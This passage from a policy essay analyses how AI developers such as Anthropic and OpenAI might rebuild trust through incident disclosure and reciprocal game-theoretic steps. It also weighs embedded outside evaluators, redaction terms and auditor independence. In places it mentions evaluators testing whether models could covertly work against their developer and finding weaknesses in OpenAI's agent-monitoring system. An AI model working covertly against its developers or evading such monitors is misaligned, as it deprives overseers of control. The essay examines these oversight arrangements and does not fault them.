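If Anthropic took eight weeks to notice the incident and told the police the next day, its monitoring was poor but its conduct afterwards was good. If it noticed within a day and then waited eight weeks to tell the police, it concealed the incident from them. Outsiders can distinguish the two cases if a developer publishes the date it noticed each incident and the date it reported it.

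The immediate response was therefore late for the police, whatever the reason. Anthropic did better with diagnosis, because it published a pattern of behaviour across many cases rather than a single embarrassing story. It then made an unusually firm reform by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and announced within a week that it had admitted METR's staff as embedded evaluators. It is too early to say whether these changes have worked.

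Disclosures like this one can rebuild trust, but they do so slowly. Suppose a candid developer reports 90% of its incidents before outsiders find them, and a secretive one reports 50%. Each time a developer reports an incident first, a critic's odds that the developer is candid should rise by a factor of 1.8 (90 divided by 50). A critic who starts out 20% confident that the developer is candid would need five such reports to pass 80%. An incident that outsiders find first divides the odds by five (50 divided by 10), which cancels almost three of those reports. On these invented figures, the German website would reduce a critic's trust in OpenAI by more than disclosing two other incidents raised it.

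### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Employees know more than critics about whether a developer has really repaired trust, so their departures are worth examining. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and the Associated Press reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told NPR he was worried because he had watched AI systems improve faster than anyone was learning to control them.

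Coxon had lost confidence in the companies' judgement, but he had not caught them in a lie. An apology or a corrected document would not answer his objection, which is to the race itself. He was also more hopeful than many critics, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement to slow down more achievable. Four days after his posts, Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation added to the pressure on them, though the summer's incidents had already created a lot of it.

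Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October bears more directly on whether outsiders can rely on what a developer publishes. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current policy on catastrophic risk and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that rules and laws weren't enough without a change of culture. He wrote that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

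In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson criticizes how OpenAI works but doesn't accuse it of publishing false safety reports, so his departure doesn't prove that the reports were dishonest. It is still strong evidence of lost trust, because he knew the material better than almost anyone and had no reputation for alarmism. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about extinction than Robinson is, thought even the culture Robinson wanted would be inadequate for superintelligence.

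Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". That is a good acknowledgement, but he was speaking only for himself. OpenAI could act on the criticism by hiring senior safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power and giving them authority to delay a launch. After a year, outsiders could check whether it had hired such engineers.

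Such rules may not please everyone. Siemens employees resented controls that outsiders admired. Robinson, by contrast, left OpenAI because he thought its controls were too weak. A developer that tightens its procedures may win back people like him but annoy colleagues who want to ship faster.

Resignations are also a biased measure of trust, since people who are content with their employer rarely explain publicly why they stay. Gillespie and Dietz recommend measuring trust regularly as part of evaluation. A developer could have an outside body survey its staff every six months on whether they would expect management to disclose a serious incident promptly, and publish the results even when they were bad.

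## Using reciprocal steps and outside checks

A developer and a critic who both want to cooperate can spend years punishing each other over one misunderstanding. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of how this happens. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the developer either shares its test results or withholds them, and the critic either reports on the developer fairly or attacks it whatever it does. The table gives the usual points for this game, with the developer's first.

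| | Critic is fair | Critic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Players who will meet again can do better by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

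### One misread move

Suppose both players follow tit-for-tat strictly, and the critic makes one mistake. In round 2, the developer puts its results in an appendix, but the critic misses them and thinks the developer withheld them.

| Round | Developer | Critic | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shares | Fair | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | Shares, but the critic thinks it withheld | Fair | Both copy round 1 |
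| 3 | Shares | Attacks | The critic punishes the supposed withholding |
| 4 | Withholds | Fair | The developer punishes the attack, while the critic rewards the sharing in round 3 |
| 5 | Shares | Attacks | Each copies the other's last move |
| 6 | Withholds | Fair | Each copies the other's last move |

The two players alternate like this until one of them makes another mistake, and they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. By round 4 both have real grievances, because the critic has attacked without cause and the developer has withheld results. An outsider will blame the critic if they start reading at round 3 and the developer if they start at round 4.

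A second mistake might restore cooperation, but it might also leave both players defecting. Over a very long game in which either player occasionally errs, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the first table. They average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin. This holds however rare the mistakes are, because a strict player never acts to end a feud.

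In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested two ways of handling mistakes by playing them against the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second tournament. Each move had a 1% chance of being reversed. Generous players let one defection in ten go unpunished, while contrite players accept punishment for their own mistakes without retaliating. Generosity did very well against strategies not designed to handle mistakes. Contrition did even better once the other strategies had adapted to mistakes.

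If both players in the feud above forgave one time in ten, they would retaliate nine times on average before one of them let it drop. More forgiveness would end the feud sooner, but too much makes cheating pay. A developer that withholds once gains 2 points, and if the critic retaliates in the next round it loses 3. If the critic forgives a share g of offences, cheating fails to pay as long as:

3 × (1 − g) > 2

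The critic can therefore safely forgive up to a third of offences. If it forgave one in four, the feud would last three retaliations on average.

Contrition ends a feud faster, but only if the player at fault knows he is at fault. If the developer's staff had simply forgotten to publish the results, the developer could accept one attack, keep sharing, and be back on good terms with the critic by round 4. But in the example, the developer did nothing wrong and sees an unprovoked attack, while the critic doesn't know he misread anything, so somebody has to show him the appendix. Between developers and critics, misreadings are probably at least as common as slips, so both sides need some generosity and a quick way to establish what happened.

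The model doesn't fit every critic, because a campaigner who wants a developer to close gains little from its cooperation.

### Osgood's announced steps

When both sides have been defecting for a long time, tit-for-tat keeps them defecting until one of them cooperates first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described how the United States or the Soviet Union could do this without taking a foolish risk. One side announces a conciliatory step in advance and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the other has promised anything. It invites the other side to respond in whatever way it chooses. The other side must be able to verify the step, and the step must be small enough that the first side can still defend itself if the gesture fails. If the other side responds well, the first side takes a larger step. If the other side takes advantage, the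 first side retaliates in proportion and later tries again.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and that August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The case is encouraging but hardly conclusive, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier and they had been negotiating over tests for years.

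Osgood's advice to start small conflicts with the logic of costly signals, because an insincere party can easily make a small gesture. His answer was to take many steps that the other side can check one by one, so that an insincere party would have to keep making concessions to maintain the pretense.

### The exchange of 12 September 2026

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same game to the developers. Each may prefer that everyone slow down but fear slowing down alone. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay with a three-part plan for slowing down. He said Anthropic would do the first part unilaterally. The second part needed agreement among companies, and the third needed agreement among governments.

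*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces the posts that followed. Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". They would check that Anthropic follows its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess whether models are aligned during training. Sam Altman soon replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were "a great idea, and we will do the same". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit him to anything. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

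Amodei's offer had most of the features Osgood wanted. He announced it publicly, didn't make it depend on OpenAI, and chose something that outsiders could check. He also got a matching promise the same day. But neither man gave a date or said what access like an employee's would include, so each company could later decide for itself what it had promised. Both companies were also under heavy pressure after the summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so goodwill wasn't the only motive.

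### What Anthropic and OpenAI then did

On 15 October, 33 days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

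Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work.

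Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own scope.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with its methods, conclusions and limitations |
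| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Not announced | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

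OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), allows the assessors to publish independently, but lets the company redact confidential information and ask for delays. The most detailed terms are Apollo's, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

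OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

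The two programmes differ most clearly in METR's assignment, which is broad at Anthropic and narrow at OpenAI. Since the same organisation works with both, its abilities can't explain the difference. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

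Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge in its announcement, and instead linked the programme to a less demanding White House accord. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why, given Altman's promise, they were "having these conversations at all".

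Altman made a commitment that OpenAI hasn't yet kept. It's too early to say OpenAI has broken it, because he set no deadline and the company calls this a first phase. The plan for Transluce to study how test results influence release decisions in 2027 is progress. If OpenAI's second phase still excludes Slack, free conversation with staff and any check on its own compliance, critics will have good reason to call the promise broken.

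### What the evaluators have published

The embedded teams have had little time, so most of the evidence on outside checks comes from earlier or separate work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review alongside the original, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report, and explained how the two reviews differed.

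METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. On 20 October it published its assessment of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Both judgements can be right, because a company can correctly conclude that a risk is low using a method that wouldn't have detected a high one.

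The review that got the most attention came out on 5 November, together with a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was advancing nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

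Inside access mattered here because much of the acceleration appeared only in models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's judgement mattered too. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, while an outsider with a leaked copy of the poll might have put the highest one in a headline.

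METR also compared the public risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. The finding doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because the company might have removed details for commercial reasons without noticing the overall effect. The criticism appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had the most reason to want it kept quiet.

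Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, in comments Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Karnofsky's worry that threshold findings could be biased is a good reason to have someone else check them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

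The November study's weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a respectable reason, but a developer could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its progress. He added that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so it doesn't test the terms they work under.

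OpenAI tried an early form of embedding from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR also lists a similar three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March, which found several new weaknesses too, so the finding doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring was worse than Anthropic's.

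### When the risk of getting caught deters

Evaluators can also influence what a developer does before they publish anything. A developer that cares only about money will report honestly when:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a developer could launch a month early and earn an extra $60 million by leaving a failed test out of its safety report. If the public found out, the developer would lose $400 million in cancelled contracts, fines and resignations. Honest reporting is more profitable only if the chance of detection is above 15% (60 divided by 400). The table, which also uses invented figures, shows how the terms of an evaluator's agreement change this calculation.

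| Terms | Chance that the public learns | Loss if it does ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes freely | 20% | 400 | 80 | No |
| The developer can redact half of such findings | 10% | 400 | 40 | Yes |
| The developer can delay publication until the model is out of date | 20% | 240 | 48 | Yes |
| The developer can redact half, but the evaluator can say that a redaction hides something important | 10% in full, 10% in outline | 400 in full, 250 in outline | 65 | No |

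A right to redact can therefore cancel the whole effect of having an evaluator, even one who finds as much as before. A delay does similar damage because many customers no longer care by the time they find out. The last row shows why METR's right to dispute redactions at Anthropic and Apollo's right to explain them at OpenAI matter more than they may seem to. The July pilot at OpenAI resembled the second row. The right to complain deters redaction only if readers react when an evaluator uses it, and they will stop reacting if evaluators complain about every redaction.

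Misreadings weaken deterrence too. If an honest developer might also be accused, and would lose just as much, the first term has to be the difference between a cheating developer's risk of accusation and an honest one's. Suppose critics would wrongly accuse an honest developer 8% of the time. Cheating then raises the developer's risk by only 12 percentage points, from 8% to 20%. The added expected loss is 12% of $400 million, or $48 million, which is less than the $60 million the developer gains by cheating.

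The formula covers only deliberate concealment, not incidents that a developer has not noticed. It may also give punishment too much weight, since only the expected chance of detection seemed to matter in the Australian nursing homes.

### Checking and goodwill

Engineers who work alongside auditors might resent the control, as some participants in the laboratory experiments did, and share information less freely. This risk is probably smaller when the company has invited the auditors, much as agreed minimums did less harm in the experiments. Anthropic also tells its employees that they can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

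OpenAI can argue that Apollo's terms will help employees speak more freely, because Apollo can't publish a stray remark without confirmation. But asking the company to confirm a remark may reveal who made it. METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff would protect a worried engineer better than a list of approved names.

### How openness can raise suspicion

Letting in outside evaluators can make a developer look less safe, because closer scrutiny uncovers more incidents. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents a year and the public hears about a tenth of them. The developer then lets in evaluators, who bring half of its incidents to light, and improves its safeguards enough to cut the yearly total to 30. The number of publicly known incidents rises from 4 to 15, so the company looks almost four times worse even though it has a quarter fewer incidents. A rival that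 also has 40 incidents but lets in no evaluators still has only 4 that the public knows about.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing how much they searched as well as what they found, so that readers can compare rates. When a number is alarming, critics can help by asking whether the conduct changed or only the amount of searching. Redactions cause a different kind of suspicion, because readers tend to imagine that they hide something bad. A developer can limit this by letting the evaluator state the category of each redaction and whether the removal changed the strength of a conclusion.

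More openness will still make some people trust developers less, and that isn't always a failure. Many readers of METR's November study became more worried about how fast Anthropic was moving, and if METR is right, their increased worry was justified.

### Whether access buys silence

Accepting access lets a critic learn more but limits what they can say. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. A developer can therefore advertise an outside evaluation that was unlikely to find much.

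One way to judge an arrangement is by what the evaluators published that they couldn't have learned from outside. METR's work at Anthropic does well on this test, even with the redactions, because only internal data could have shown that the public risk report was too mild. The summer pilot at OpenAI does less well, although the public learned from it that the monitoring had gaps.

Employees can fall silent too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right without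 knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, an employee who isn't on the approved list and has seen colleagues dismissed may reasonably decide to keep bad news to himself. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a rule that protects any employee who gives an assessor information relevant to safety.

### Capture, and who picks the auditor

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators, who know that they might not be invited back after a harsh report.

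Money makes this worse in some cases than in others. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million raised in six months, so it can afford to lose a client. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Its work at OpenAI includes helping to fix training runs, so its assignment looks more like consulting than inspection. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down.

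METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is evidence against capture so far. The pressure on an evaluator will increase if it ever finds something that should stop a launch.

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required polluting plants to hire their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, though they weren't selected for honesty, and the plants they audited cut their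 pollution. Rechecking audits of AI models would be harder, because their risks are harder to measure than smoke.

New audit requirements for AI developers only partly match that design. The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September encouraged them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure. Still, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedures would fill the largest gap in OpenAI's programme.

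State laws are firmer but slower. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A fine of that size couldn't deter the developer in the example above from pursuing an extra $60 million, even if detection were certain. Most of the deterrence would have to come from customers, investors and staff who read the company's required disclosures. A state that wanted to make auditors harder for developers to capture could copy Gujarat, assigning them by lot and paying them from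 a fund that all large developers pay into.
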